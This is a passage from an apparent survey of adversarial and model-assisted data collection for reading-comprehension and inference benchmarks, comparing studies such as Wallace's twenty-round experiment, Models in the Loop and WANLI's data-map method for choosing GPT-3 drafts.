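Adding the new questions to 23,100 ordinary ones did not solve the problem. Trained on the ordinary questions alone, RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the MRQA datasets. Adding the standard set raised the average to 47.7% and adding the random set raised it to 47.0%, but adding the fooled set lowered it to 42.2%. The choice of which failures to train on evidently matters. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes software that sorts a model's failures on natural language inference into types and learns which types are most useful for retraining.

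The results also depended on which model the questions were written against. Questions written against ELECTRA gave RoBERTa smaller gains on two of the three adversarial tests, and gave ELECTRA no clear gain. *Models in the Loop* (2021), a study of generative assistants, also found gains on adversarial tests and a slight loss on ordinary ones. Unlike Kaushik and colleagues' study, it found that training on adversarial data improved models' performance in other domains.

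Writers also changed what they asked about. Among 1,130 questions held out from each set, 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, and writers who noticed this had a financial reason to avoid asking for them.

### Difficulty for other models

Kaushik and colleagues used the questions mainly as training data. A good test question also has to be hard for models other than the one its writer tried to fool. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* with 4,340 multiple-choice questions. They randomly assigned trained writers to work either with a model to fool, UnifiedQA, or without one. The passages came from seven sources, from children's stories to graduate-school entrance exams. Writers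 earned $2.00 per question, plus $1.00 if it fooled the model, and could submit a question after three failed attempts to fool it.

| Accuracy | Written without a model | Written against UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 72.4% | 27.1% |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6% | 67.4% |
| People | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The adversarial questions lowered UnifiedQA's score by 45 points but the eight other models' scores by 14, so about two-thirds of the apparent difficulty was specific to UnifiedQA, the model the writers were trying to fool. People's scores fell by only 3 points, so the gap between people and the eight other models grew from 7.5 to 18.3 points. Slightly fewer of the adversarial questions were valid (88.7%, against 92.0% of the ordinary ones), but poor questions do not explain the wider gap, because it also grew, from 8.8 to 21.5 points, when Sugawara and colleagues counted only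 the questions on which both checkers agreed with the writer.

The hard questions were less varied in form. More of them were "how many" questions or generic ones, such as "which of the following is correct?", that could follow almost any passage. The choice of passage had little effect on difficulty. The gap between people and models was largest on questions about children's stories.

A trial by Nangia and colleagues showed that expert training can also get harder questions from writers, without a live model. Feedback from other crowdworkers did not help, and neither did asking writers to explain their questions.

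### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Both trials used opponent models that never changed. Supporters of dynamic adversarial data collection expect the benefit to come from retraining the opponent. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of retraining over many rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

Years of large-scale collection would have cost too much, so they reduced the task to ten premises. These were paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as Michael Faraday's childhood and experiments on yellow fever. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about them, and the only labels were "entailed" and "not entailed". Three groups each wrote 550 hypotheses a round for 20 rounds:

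- One group wrote without a model.
- One group wrote against a fixed model, a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER.
- One group started with the same RoBERTa, which Wallace and colleagues retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far.

Each round took about a day, and the groups worked at the same time of day. Writers facing a model earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled it and passed a check. At least three other workers labelled every hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. A hypothesis was kept if all three agreed or, when they disagreed, if four out of five workers did. Of the 11,000 hypotheses per group, 7,684 were kept in the group without a model, 7,102 in the fixed-model group and 6,911 in the updated-model group. No worker belonged to more than one group, but Wallace and colleagues do not describe assigning them at random, so differences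 between the writers could explain part of the results.

Hypotheses about Faraday from the last round show the kind of change the researchers were hoping for. Someone without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage says almost directly. Someone facing the updated model wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." To confirm this, a reader has to notice that Faraday's father was one of ten children.

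For the final test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 items about the same ten premises without a model in the loop. They removed 21 items because too few people chose the intended label, and people scored 93.2% on the rest.

Models trained on the unaided items did best for the first four rounds. Their accuracy then levelled off, while models trained on the adversarial items kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated-model group's items scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on unaided items, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. Training on the fixed-model group's items gave significantly better results than training on unaided items, but significantly worse results than training on the updated-model group's items.

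The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a different kind of model from the one the writers faced. After training on all 20 rounds, ALBERT scored 83.1% with the unaided items, 84.6% with the fixed-model items and 85.8% with the updated-model items. It made 16% fewer errors with the updated-model items than with the unaided ones, compared with 26% fewer for the kind of model the writers faced, so some of the benefit may depend on training that same kind of model.

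Adversarial items also cost about twice as much, because they took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, since more ordinary items had stopped helping much. This applies to projects that need hundreds of items about the same material. A project that could afford only a few rounds would have done better with ordinary items.

### How much more varied the items were

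Wallace and colleagues also compared the three collections directly, after cutting them to the same number of items.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other item | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
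| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Items reusing the premise's words that are entailed | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The similarity row uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words two sentences share. Syntactic complexity measures how far a sentence's grammatical structure branches to the left, which tends to make the sentence harder to follow. Complexity rose from round to round with the updated model but stayed about level in the other groups.

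The differences in variety are small. Writers facing the updated model used 10% more distinct word pairs than unaided writers, but their hypotheses were also 20% longer. Longer sentences contain more pairs, so length alone could account for the increase. Similarity between items is less affected by length, but it fell by only 1.7 points. Items written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written without a model, which suggests that writers kept exploiting the same unfixed weaknesses.

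The change in artefacts needs a similar correction. Hypothesis-only accuracy was almost 6 points lower on the updated-model items than on the unaided items. But 58.5% of the unaided items were "not entailed", compared with 54.6% of the updated-model items, so always guessing that label would also have scored about 4 points lower. If the held-out items had the same balance of labels, the hypothesis-only model's lead over guessing fell only from about 17 points to 15.

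Another artefact in many inference datasets is that a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is more likely to be entailed. Among the unaided items, 54.2% of such hypotheses were entailed, compared with 41.5% of all items. With the updated model, the figures were 47.3% and 45.4%, so repetition was almost useless as a clue to the label.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial questions made models worse on most unfamiliar tests, while Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial items made them better. Differences in what the two studies tested explain most of this disagreement.

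Wallace and colleagues tested models on new expert-written items about premises the models had already trained on. They also used two tests with other premises, MultiNLI and HANS, the second of which is designed to catch models that rely on shared words. On both, models from all three groups did about as well as each other and the original RoBERTa. After 20 rounds, adversarial writing had improved the models on familiar passages but not on these two tests. Kaushik and colleagues did not test their models on expert-written questions about the training passages.

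The amount of data per passage also differed. The fooled set had about three questions per passage, while Wallace's final sets had about 700 hypotheses per premise. Ordinary writing was also ahead in Wallace's early rounds, when models had seen few items. Retraining the model that writers were trying to fool can explain only part of the later reversal, because the fixed-model group's items also overtook the unaided ones. Some of the change must have come from having more adversarial items.

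Kaushik's models lost accuracy on unfamiliar tests, but Wallace's did not. Wallace and colleagues had other people check every item and kept the ones that had failed to fool the model, so their collection is more like Kaushik's random set than his set of questions that fooled the model. They had also trained their models on three large datasets beforehand. In Kaushik's trial, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when RoBERTa was trained on the random set together with ordinary questions.

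The tasks also differed, and nobody has repeated the 20-round experiment with question answering on this scale. The expert test itself may have favoured models trained on adversarial items, because its writers loosely based its range of challenges on the tags that Williams and colleagues had developed for Adversarial NLI.

### A theory of dynamic benchmarks

More rounds helped in Wallace's experiment, but they need not always do so. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied mathematically how much improvement repeated rounds can guarantee. They describe the process as a loop:

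1. A model trains on the current data until its error rate on them is at most ε.
2. Annotators find all the cases in the whole task that this model gets wrong.
3. The new data are an equal mix of the starting data and the failures of each model so far. The next model trains on this mix.

At the end, all the models vote on every case. Real annotators find only some of a model's failures, so the theory makes dynamic benchmarks look better than they would be in practice.

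Suppose the starting data represent the whole task well. Model 1 then fails on at most ε of all cases. Half of model 2's training data consists of model 1's failures. Since model 2's total error is at most ε, it can fail on at most 2ε of that half. Models 1 and 2 therefore fail together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for models 1 and 3, and 6ε² for models 2 and 3. A vote among three models goes wrong only if at least two of them do, so:

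error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, three rounds are enough to bring the error down to 0.11% or less.

After that, progress can stall. Each model's failures make up a smaller share of the mix as rounds accumulate. In round 10 the mix has ten equal parts, so a model can fail on a fraction 10ε of any one part and still keep its total error within ε. It may therefore get old cases wrong again. Shirali and colleagues construct an example in which every model misses the same small block of cases. The block is such a small part of each model's failures that later models can keep missing it, and voting does not help because all the models get it wrong. For any number of rounds, there is such an example in which the vote's error is at least ε²/8.

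Mislabelled items make this problem worse. If more than ε of all cases have random labels, no model can learn those labels, so annotators keep finding these cases as apparent model failures. The cases soon make up a substantial share of the data, and models trained on it may do badly on ordinary cases. This is a practical risk, since checking confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors in Adversarial NLI.

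Under the same assumptions, a more complicated design can reduce the error further, to the order of ε³. It runs three rounds, combines the resulting models by vote, treats the combined model as a single opponent and repeats the whole procedure twice more, for nine rounds in total.

Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simpler loop with small models on SNLI and on a set of labelled pictures. They gave more weight to the items that earlier models had missed instead of asking people for new ones. They used only items that one model of the same design had already classified correctly, so zero error was possible, but the average error of the vote never reached zero. On the pictures, runs that started badly tended to stay bad even after more rounds.

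### How the theory fits the 20-round result

The stalling theorem is consistent with Wallace's result because it concerns the worst case. Shirali and colleagues state that other sequences of models could keep improving.

The theory guarantees improvement after three rounds only when models are already accurate, with an ε below about 9%. Wallace's best RoBERTa model was wrong on 15.6% of the expert test. If ε were 15%, the upper limit would be 11ε², or about 25%, which is higher than ε. The lower limit in the worst case, ε²/8, would be about 0.3%, far below anything Wallace's models achieved.

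A round also means something different in the theory than in Wallace's experiment. In the theory, annotators find every failure before the next model is trained. In the experiment, about 120 people wrote 550 hypotheses a day, and only some fooled the model. Twenty such rounds may reveal fewer of a model's weaknesses than one round in the theory.

Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy had begun to level off, still almost 9 points below human accuracy. This may be the kind of stall the theory describes, or RoBERTa may have reached the limit of what it could learn from these items.

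### Training data and test sets

Adversarial items may make poor tests even if they are useful for training. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman defends the method for training and for studying a model's weaknesses, but rejects test sets made up entirely of items that one system got wrong. Keeping only the items a particular person got wrong would likewise produce a test on which that person scores zero, but the score would not show that the person cannot read. Bowman also warns that interfaces like Wallace's can bias the labels of debatable items, because a writer who sees the model's answer and earns a bonus if it is wrong has a reason to choose a different label. Having people label the items without seeing the writer's choice, as in Wallace's experiment, should remove many of these items.

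Bowman would rather have researchers decide which skills to test, hire careful writers and check every item thoroughly, even if the test ends up smaller. Wallace's expert test was made in much the same way. In 2026, however, Akhtar and colleagues still recommended adversarial collection and regular updates, because these can delay saturation. Sugawara's results support both positions. Writing against one model made questions harder for eight others, but it also concentrated them in a few types, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence of how well a model reads in general.

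## A generator that suggests questions to the writer

A live opponent shows writers whether a question is hard enough, but they still have to think of every question themselves. In *Models in the Loop*, Max Bartolo and five co-authors gave crowdworkers a second model, called a generative annotation assistant, that proposes questions. They wanted to make adversarial writing faster while keeping its benefits. The task was extractive question answering about Wikipedia passages, as in Bartolo's earlier *Beat the AI*.

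### How the assistant works

In the basic version, a worker produces each question as follows:

1. The worker reads a passage and highlights the words that will be the answer.
2. The worker clicks a "Generate Question" button, and the generator proposes a question with that answer.
3. The worker accepts the suggestion, edits it, rejects it and writes a different question, or asks for another one. The worker can also change the highlighted answer.
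4. If the setting includes an opponent, that model answers the question and the worker sees whether it was right.
5. Three other people check whether the question and its answer are valid.

The answer comes before the question, the reverse of the order in *Beat the AI*, because the generator takes it as input.

The generator was BART, an early text-generating model, which the researchers trained to write a question from a passage and an answer. They made three versions, one trained on SQuAD, one on AdversarialQA and one on both. The SQuAD version imitates questions that people wrote without testing them against a model, and the AdversarialQA version imitates questions that a model had answered incorrectly.

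The software chose each word at random from the smallest group of likely next words whose probabilities add up to 75%, because always looking for the most probable wording would have made the questions more alike. It also prepared many questions in advance, so workers rarely had to wait for one.

### Which suggestion the writer sees first

The generator can produce many questions for the same answer, and the researchers compared three ways of ordering them, called samplers:

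- The likelihood sampler starts with the question that the generator considers most probable.
- The adversarial sampler runs the opponent on the candidates in advance. It starts with the question on which the opponent's answer overlaps least with the intended one, as measured by F1.
- The uncertainty sampler starts with the question on which the opponent has the least confidence in its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

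One passage in the study describes an ice hockey player's record shot, clocked at 105.4 mph (169.7 km/h). Suppose a worker highlights "105.4 mph" and the generator produces three questions. The likelihood sampler first shows the most probable question, which the opponent answers correctly and with high confidence. The adversarial sampler first shows the question that the opponent answers with "169.7 km/h", because that answer shares no words with "105.4 mph" and so has an F1 of 0. The uncertainty sampler first shows the question that the opponent answers correctly but with low probability.

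The km/h answer also shows why people have to check apparent failures, since it is the same speed in different units. The researchers expected the adversarial and uncertainty samplers to produce worse questions, but hoped that a flawed question about something difficult for the opponent would still be a better starting point than a clean, easy one.

Some settings also used answer prompting, in which a separate model chooses the answer. The worker then starts with a complete question and answer, so the job is more like checking than writing, although the worker can still change both.

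### Twenty settings

The researchers combined these parts in twenty ways:

- Two settings had no generator. One had no opponent either, and the other was ordinary adversarial writing. These are the baselines.
- Three had a generator but no opponent. They used the SQuAD version with each of the three samplers, to find out how far suggestions could go without any adversarial data.
- Nine had an opponent and a generator, with every combination of the three versions and the three samplers.
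- Six added answer prompting to an opponent and a generator. They used the AdversarialQA version and the combined version with each sampler.

The researchers randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to a setting and did not tell them which generator or sampler they were using. Base pay was the same in every setting, and workers facing an opponent earned a bonus for each confirmed model error. The finished sets contain 2,000 questions per setting, and 1,559 people contributed to them.

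The opponent was a version of ELECTRA trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and a large number of machine-written adversarial questions. It led the Dynabench ranking for question answering at the time, with an F1 of 94.5% on SQuAD. Workers could submit questions that the opponent had answered correctly, which *Beat the AI* did not allow, so the opponent's error rates are far lower here.

The table shows nine of the twenty settings. Times are medians per question. The last two columns give the F1 of a new ELECTRA model trained on the 2,000 questions from each setting.

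| Opponent | Help for the writer | Time | vMER | F1 on AdversarialQA questions written against BERT | Average F1 on MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| No | SQuAD generator, likelihood | 37.5 s | 0.62% | 25.3 | 53.6 |
| No | SQuAD generator, adversarial | 55.6 s | 4.02% | 26.1 | 54.3 |
| Yes | None | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Yes | SQuAD generator, uncertainty | 62.1 s | 2.41% | 31.1 | 58.4 |
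| Yes | AdversarialQA generator, adversarial | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 34.9 | 56.7 |
| Yes | AdversarialQA generator, likelihood, answer prompts | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Yes | AdversarialQA generator, adversarial, answer prompts | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 36.2 | 55.2 |
| Yes | Combined generator, adversarial, answer prompts | 56.3 s | 9.53% | 35.5 | 55.5 |

### Speed and error rate

*Models in the Loop* reports a fivefold increase in the error rate and a 37% saving in time compared with ordinary adversarial writing, but these figures come from different settings. The setting with the highest error rate, 9.53%, took 56.3 seconds, only 8% faster than the baseline. The 37% saving came from the fastest setting with an opponent, which took 38.5 seconds and had an error rate of 5.63%, three times the baseline. One setting came close to both, with an error rate of 9.46% at 44.2 seconds, a saving of 28%.

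In that setting, workers spent about 11 minutes for each confirmed model error, compared with 81 minutes in ordinary adversarial writing. The shorter time matters to a project that wants a test made up of such errors. But even at the highest rate, only about 95 of every 1,000 questions would produce a confirmed error, and the opponent could answer most of the rest.

Answer prompting accounts for most of the time saved against an opponent. Without it, workers were slower than the baseline in six of the nine assisted settings, taking 72.1 seconds in one. A difficult suggestion takes time to understand and repair. Workers were faster with answer prompts than without them in all six matched pairs of settings. With answer prompts, the error rate rose in five of these pairs and fell slightly in the sixth, from 4.87% to 4.48%.

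A generator's suggestions can also make writers faster without making their questions harder. In the settings without an opponent, the likelihood sampler cut the time per question by a third, but the error rate stayed at about 0.6%.

### Value as training data

The fastest setting with an opponent produced the largest gain in training. A model trained on its questions scored 40.3 on the AdversarialQA questions written against BERT, 6.1 points higher than the same kind of model trained on the baseline's questions. It also scored 3.8 points higher than the baseline model on the questions written against RoBERTa. No assisted setting beat the baseline on the questions written against BiDAF.

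These gains depended on the generator's training data. Scores on the BERT questions were above the baseline's 34.2 in all six settings with a generator trained only on AdversarialQA, but between 27.7 and 31.1 in the three settings that combined the SQuAD generator with an opponent. The BERT questions also come from AdversarialQA, so the generator may have passed on the style of the test along with any real skill. The opponent, which was trained directly on AdversarialQA and much other data, scored 71.5 on the same questions. A project that already has AdversarialQA may gain more from training on it than from paying for 2,000 questions modelled on it.

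On MRQA, the collection of 12 mostly unfamiliar datasets, none of the 18 assisted settings matched the adversarial baseline's 58.8, though the closest scored 58.4. The fastest setting with an opponent did better than the baseline on DROP, the test of counting and arithmetic that was also the exception in Kaushik's trial, but worse on the other 11 datasets. Still, every assisted setting with an opponent beat the 52.0 from ordinary writing without one.

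When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the MRQA baseline rose to 60.1, and two assisted settings scored slightly higher, at 60.6 and 61.0. Differences this small could be chance. On the BERT questions, the fastest setting's lead over the baseline grew to 9.3 points, a much clearer gain.

A higher error rate did not reliably mean better training data. Writers who used the adversarial sampler without an opponent caused model errors at more than twice the baseline rate, yet a model trained on their questions scored 8 points lower on the BERT questions and 4.5 points lower on MRQA. Perhaps facing an opponent changes all the questions people write, even those that fail to beat it, which would be in line with Kaushik's trial. The researchers treat the error rate as a sign of variety, but they did not measure variety directly. Sugawara's harder questions were less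 varied in form.

### Who supplied the difficulty

The generator, sampler, opponent, bonus and writer can all affect how hard a finished question is. The researchers used the SQuAD generator both with and without an opponent, which separates some of these effects. The table gives the error rates.

| Suggestions | No opponent | Opponent and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 1.86% |
| Likelihood sampler | 0.62% | 2.25% |
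| Adversarial sampler | 4.02% | 4.66% |
| Uncertainty sampler | 2.77% | 2.41% |

The opponent and bonus tripled the model's error rate when writers had no suggestions, but added only 0.6 points when the adversarial sampler chose suggestions. With about 2,000 questions per setting, a difference that small could easily be chance. Writers with no opponent or bonus produced six times as many model errors when this sampler chose their suggestions.

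The sampler had done part of the writers' work by running the opponent on the candidate questions and moving the ones the opponent got wrong to the top, so a writer could raise the error rate just by accepting them. Because the sampler selected questions against one particular copy of one model, some of them probably exploit chance quirks of that copy, as with AdversarialQA. The study did not measure how hard the questions were for other models.

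However, writers cannot have passed on every suggestion unchanged. If they had, and the top suggestions had usually been valid questions that beat the opponent, the error rate would have been far above 10%. Most of the failures disappeared between the suggestion and the finished item. Writers may have ignored suggestions, made faulty ones easier while repairing them, or submitted faulty ones that the checkers then did not confirm. For some answers, there may have been no candidate that beat the opponent.

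The study cannot show how much the writers added, because none of its twenty settings sent the generator's suggestions straight to the checkers. The difference between the error rate in such a setting and the error rate with a writer would measure the writer's contribution.

Writers requested an average of 0.67 suggestions per question with the likelihood sampler and 0.87 with the adversarial one. The average was 0.91 in the settings with answer prompts and 0.73 in those without. Since these averages are below one, writers completed some questions without requesting a suggestion. They did so for at least 33% of questions with the likelihood sampler and at least 9% with answer prompts, and for more if some writers made repeated requests for the same question. The paper and its appendices don't report how many suggestions writers accepted unchanged, or how much they changed the others.

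*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how much developers revised 50 rubrics drafted by a language model. Each rubric listed criteria for judging whether a software fix was correct. The median revision amounted to 14% of the draft and the largest to 70%, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. Developers deleted more than they added because the drafts were wordy, and they corrected factual errors in nine rubrics.

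A low editing rate can mean that the suggestions were good or that people accepted them too readily. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives reason to worry about the second. When annotators saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective texts, the majority's labels overlapped with the model's about 40% more than when annotators worked alone. The five annotators were most likely to agree unanimously when the suggestions were already filled in. They were labelling rather than writing, but answer prompting also fills in part of the work before the writer has thought about it.

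### Starting from existing text

A suggestion can also be a sentence somebody has already written. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, tried this for natural language inference with 19 professional annotators. For each premise from Wikipedia, the annotators wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis. In the unaided version, they typed these into three empty boxes. In one assisted version, each box already contained a copy of the premise, and in another, each contained a similar sentence from elsewhere in Wikipedia. Annotators could edit or delete this text.

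Annotators took three to four minutes per premise in every version, even when they had less typing to do. The edited items were also less useful for training. The researchers collected 8,500 items with each version, trained RoBERTa on them and then trained it further on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE. RoBERTa averaged 72.2 after training on the unaided items, 69.6 after the edited premises, 70.3 after the edited similar sentences and 67.3 with no inference items. XLNet, another model, gave the same ranking with smaller gaps.

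The edited items had fewer artefacts. A hypothesis-only model got 57.9% of the labels right in the unaided set, 45.1% where annotators had started from a similar sentence and 40.4% where they had started from the premise. In the unaided set, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions, and no word in the edited premises predicted a label nearly as strongly. Careless labelling would also lower hypothesis-only accuracy, but it would have lowered ordinary accuracy too, and that fell by only about 2 points.

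In one premise, a certain view is thought to promote Deaf people's right to collective space. The annotator shortened the sentence and changed "promote" to "demote", which turned it into a contradiction. That one word determines the label, so counting edited characters would understate the value of the writer's change.

Annotators worked on the versions one after another, and many worked on several. They had received more feedback by the later versions, which should have put the unaided items at a disadvantage, yet the unaided items still trained the best models. Bowman and colleagues suggest that writing in an empty box encourages a kind of creativity that is useful for training, and that the artefacts it also produces are tolerable. This is a guess, because they did not measure creativity.

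Removing the writing step worked no better. Vania and colleagues had workers only label sentence pairs that software had found. They also trained RoBERTa on their items before applying it to other language tasks. The items that people had written changed its average score by +0.3 points for news and −0.5 for Wikipedia, while the automatic pairs lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3 points. BERT showed hardly any difference between the two kinds. The automatic pairs also had their own artefact, because word overlap varied more with the label. In the news pairs, words that appeared in both sentences made up 47% of the distinct words in an entailed pair and 22% in a contradictory pair, compared with 24% and 18% when people wrote the hypotheses. Workers who can only choose a label cannot fix this as they could if they were editing a suggestion.

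Existing text was a more successful source of variety. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) describes the small Dynabench experiment in which some workers invented sentences to fool a sentiment model and others edited sentences from Yelp reviews. Workers given a sentence tended either to change it lightly or to rewrite most of it, and almost nobody left it unchanged or ignored it completely.

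Sentences based on reviews were longer, and longer texts contain more distinct words. To allow for this, Potts and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 sentences from each group, took five words from each sentence and counted the distinct words. Sentences based on reviews still had a much larger vocabulary, closer to that of real reviews. Many workers who wrote from scratch had found the same trick, and dozens of their sentences report somebody's opinion and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong".

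Potts and colleagues then gave every worker in the full collection review sentences to start from. Workers fooled the model in about 19% of attempts, but there was no unaided group of similar size to compare them with, so we can't tell whether the starting sentences made the results harder. At least some of the extra variety came from the people who wrote the Yelp reviews. Experiments on AI-assisted story writing test more directly whether the writers themselves become more inventive.

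### Assistants built on newer models

BART could only produce questions like the ones it had trained on. Newer models can draft answer options and advise a writer on how to make a question harder. In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used one to help people write multiple-choice questions about their own cultures. The writer supplies an idea, such as that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues, and the model turns it into a question with four options. The writer can edit the question and then try it on a live model. If it is too easy, the platform suggests revisions, such as negating the question, and drafts examples.

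Each writer could contribute only a few questions, so no single person's habits could dominate. Writers also chose their own topics, which differed by country. Food accounted for 39% of the Italian questions and religion for 24% of the Israeli ones. Five people from the relevant region then checked each question, and 1,696 of the more than 3,000 questions had an answer that at least four of the five accepted.

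In the multiple-choice version, OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested, scored 89.6%, close to people's 92.4%. Chiu and colleagues then split every question into four true-or-false statements and gave credit only if a model judged all four correctly. o1's score fell to 61.4%, so much of the apparent difficulty came from the scoring rule rather than from the writers or their assistant. The multiple-choice options also gave clues to the answer. Choosing the option closest in meaning to the country's name, without reading the question, was correct 40.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

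*CulturalTeaming* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, describes a design that can separate the effect of helping writers with their questions from the effect of letting them test those questions on a model. Writers in both conditions tried their questions on GPT-3.5 and saw its answer and confidence, but only one condition also provided drafted questions and hints for revision. A third condition, with questions drafted by the model alone, would show what the writer contributes.

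*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* describes the closest thing to such a condition, in medical practice exams at the University of Cologne in summer 2025. GPT-4o wrote a question on each of 24 topics, and a person could accept it or prompt again but did not rewrite it. Two topics needed another prompt. The difficulty index, normally the share of students who answer correctly, averaged 0.67 for these questions and 0.65 for human-written questions on the same topics. With only 24 pairs, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The exams also measured difficulty for students, and a question that students find hard may be easy for a model.

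Other recent studies measure the quality or speed of assisted work. In *LLMberjack* (2026), four annotators edited each of eight written conversations, two with a language model's help and two without. Depending on which quality they were judging, evaluators preferred the assisted version in 56% to 64% of comparisons and the unassisted version in 5% to 31%. The annotators found the model more useful for reorganising sentences than for small additions or cuts.

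In *AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), 15 people built question-answering items with two annotation tools. The median time was 10 minutes with a standard tool and 6 minutes with a model-assisted one. But the researchers supplied the questions, and the model drafted only the answers. The assisted tool also had full-text search, which the standard tool lacked, so the model may not account for all the time saved.

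One small study suggests that a language model's help may make questions less original. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) compared an instructor's own questions with questions written with a language model's help, in an eight-week undergraduate course on operating systems with 25 participants. The two kinds looked alike on the surface, but the assisted questions were, on average, closer to the textbook. That may suit a course exam, but in a reading test for models, questions that stay close to the source are usually the easy ones, as with the SQuAD questions that repeat their passage's wording.

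## WANLI: a model writes, people revise and label

WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI) is a natural language inference dataset from 2022. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write both the premise and the hypothesis of each item, then paid crowdworkers to label the items and correct them where necessary. The crowdworkers always started from a finished draft, whereas writers who work with a generative assistant can ignore its suggestions and write the question themselves.

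GPT-3 only had to continue a pattern after seeing a few examples, so it did not need to be good at inference. Much of the design therefore focused on finding patterns worth continuing.

### Data maps

To find the patterns, Liu and colleagues used a data map, a tool from *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020). A data map shows how a model's answer to each training item changes while the model learns. Training consists of several passes through the data, called epochs. After each epoch, the researchers record the probability *p* that the model gives to the item's correct label. Over *n* epochs, this gives two measures:

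confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / *n*

variability = √( [(p₁ − confidence)² + … + (pₙ − confidence)²] / *n* )

Confidence is the average probability, and variability is its standard deviation, which measures how far the probability typically is from that average. Most items in SNLI and MultiNLI have high confidence and low variability, which makes them "easy to learn". Items with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", often because their labels are wrong. Items with high variability are "ambiguous" to the model, though people may find them clear.

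Ambiguous items are useful for training. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous third of MultiNLI, it scored 66.9% on a separate diagnostic test, compared with 65.0% after training on the whole dataset and 64.6% after training on a random third. But a model also needs some easy items. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank dataset, RoBERTa learned nothing from the most ambiguous 17% of items alone. It learned normally once the researchers replaced a tenth of these with easy ones.

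### Choosing examples for GPT-3

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and took the most ambiguous 25% of the items under each label as seeds, 98,176 in total. They left out MultiNLI's telephone transcripts because GPT-3's imitations of them had needed too much revision in pilots.

For each seed, the researchers found the four items with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly. The representation is a long list of numbers that RoBERTa computes just before it outputs a label. Items with similar lists tend to need similar reasoning, even when they are about different things. In one seed, the premise gives each part a 5% probability of having no defects, and the hypothesis gives it a 95% chance of having one. One of the similar items has a premise about six US states and a hypothesis about the other 44. Another has a premise that recommends visiting in spring, autumn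 or winter and a hypothesis that the place is most crowded in summer. In all three, the reader has to work out the rest of a whole from one part of it.

GPT-3 received the five items, with the seed last, and an instruction to write another pair of sentences with the same relationship. It responded to the group about parts and wholes with a premise that 1 percent of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis that 99 percent were occupied. Liu and colleagues used Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, and asked for five new items per group. About a quarter of the drafts lacked a proper premise and hypothesis, and discarding these left 372,404 drafts.

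### Estimated max variability

The next step was to keep the drafts that were likely to be ambiguous for RoBERTa. Variability cannot measure this directly, because it requires a correct label and the drafts had none yet. It also requires the item to have been in the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore saved a copy of RoBERTa, called a checkpoint, after each epoch of its training on MultiNLI. They then ran every checkpoint on the draft, worked out the standard deviation for each of the three labels and took the largest:

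estimated max variability = max over labels *y* of SD( p₁(*y*), p₂(*y*), …, pₙ(*y*) )

Here pₙ(*y*) is the probability that checkpoint *n* gives to label *y*. Suppose there are three checkpoints and they give these probabilities for one draft:

| Label | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
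| Contradiction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The average for entailment is about 0.467. The three probabilities differ from it by −0.267, 0.233 and 0.033. The squared differences add up to 0.127. A third of that is 0.042, and the square root of 0.042 gives a standard deviation of about 0.21. This is the largest of the three standard deviations, so it is the draft's estimated max variability. A draft would score 0 if every checkpoint gave the same probabilities.

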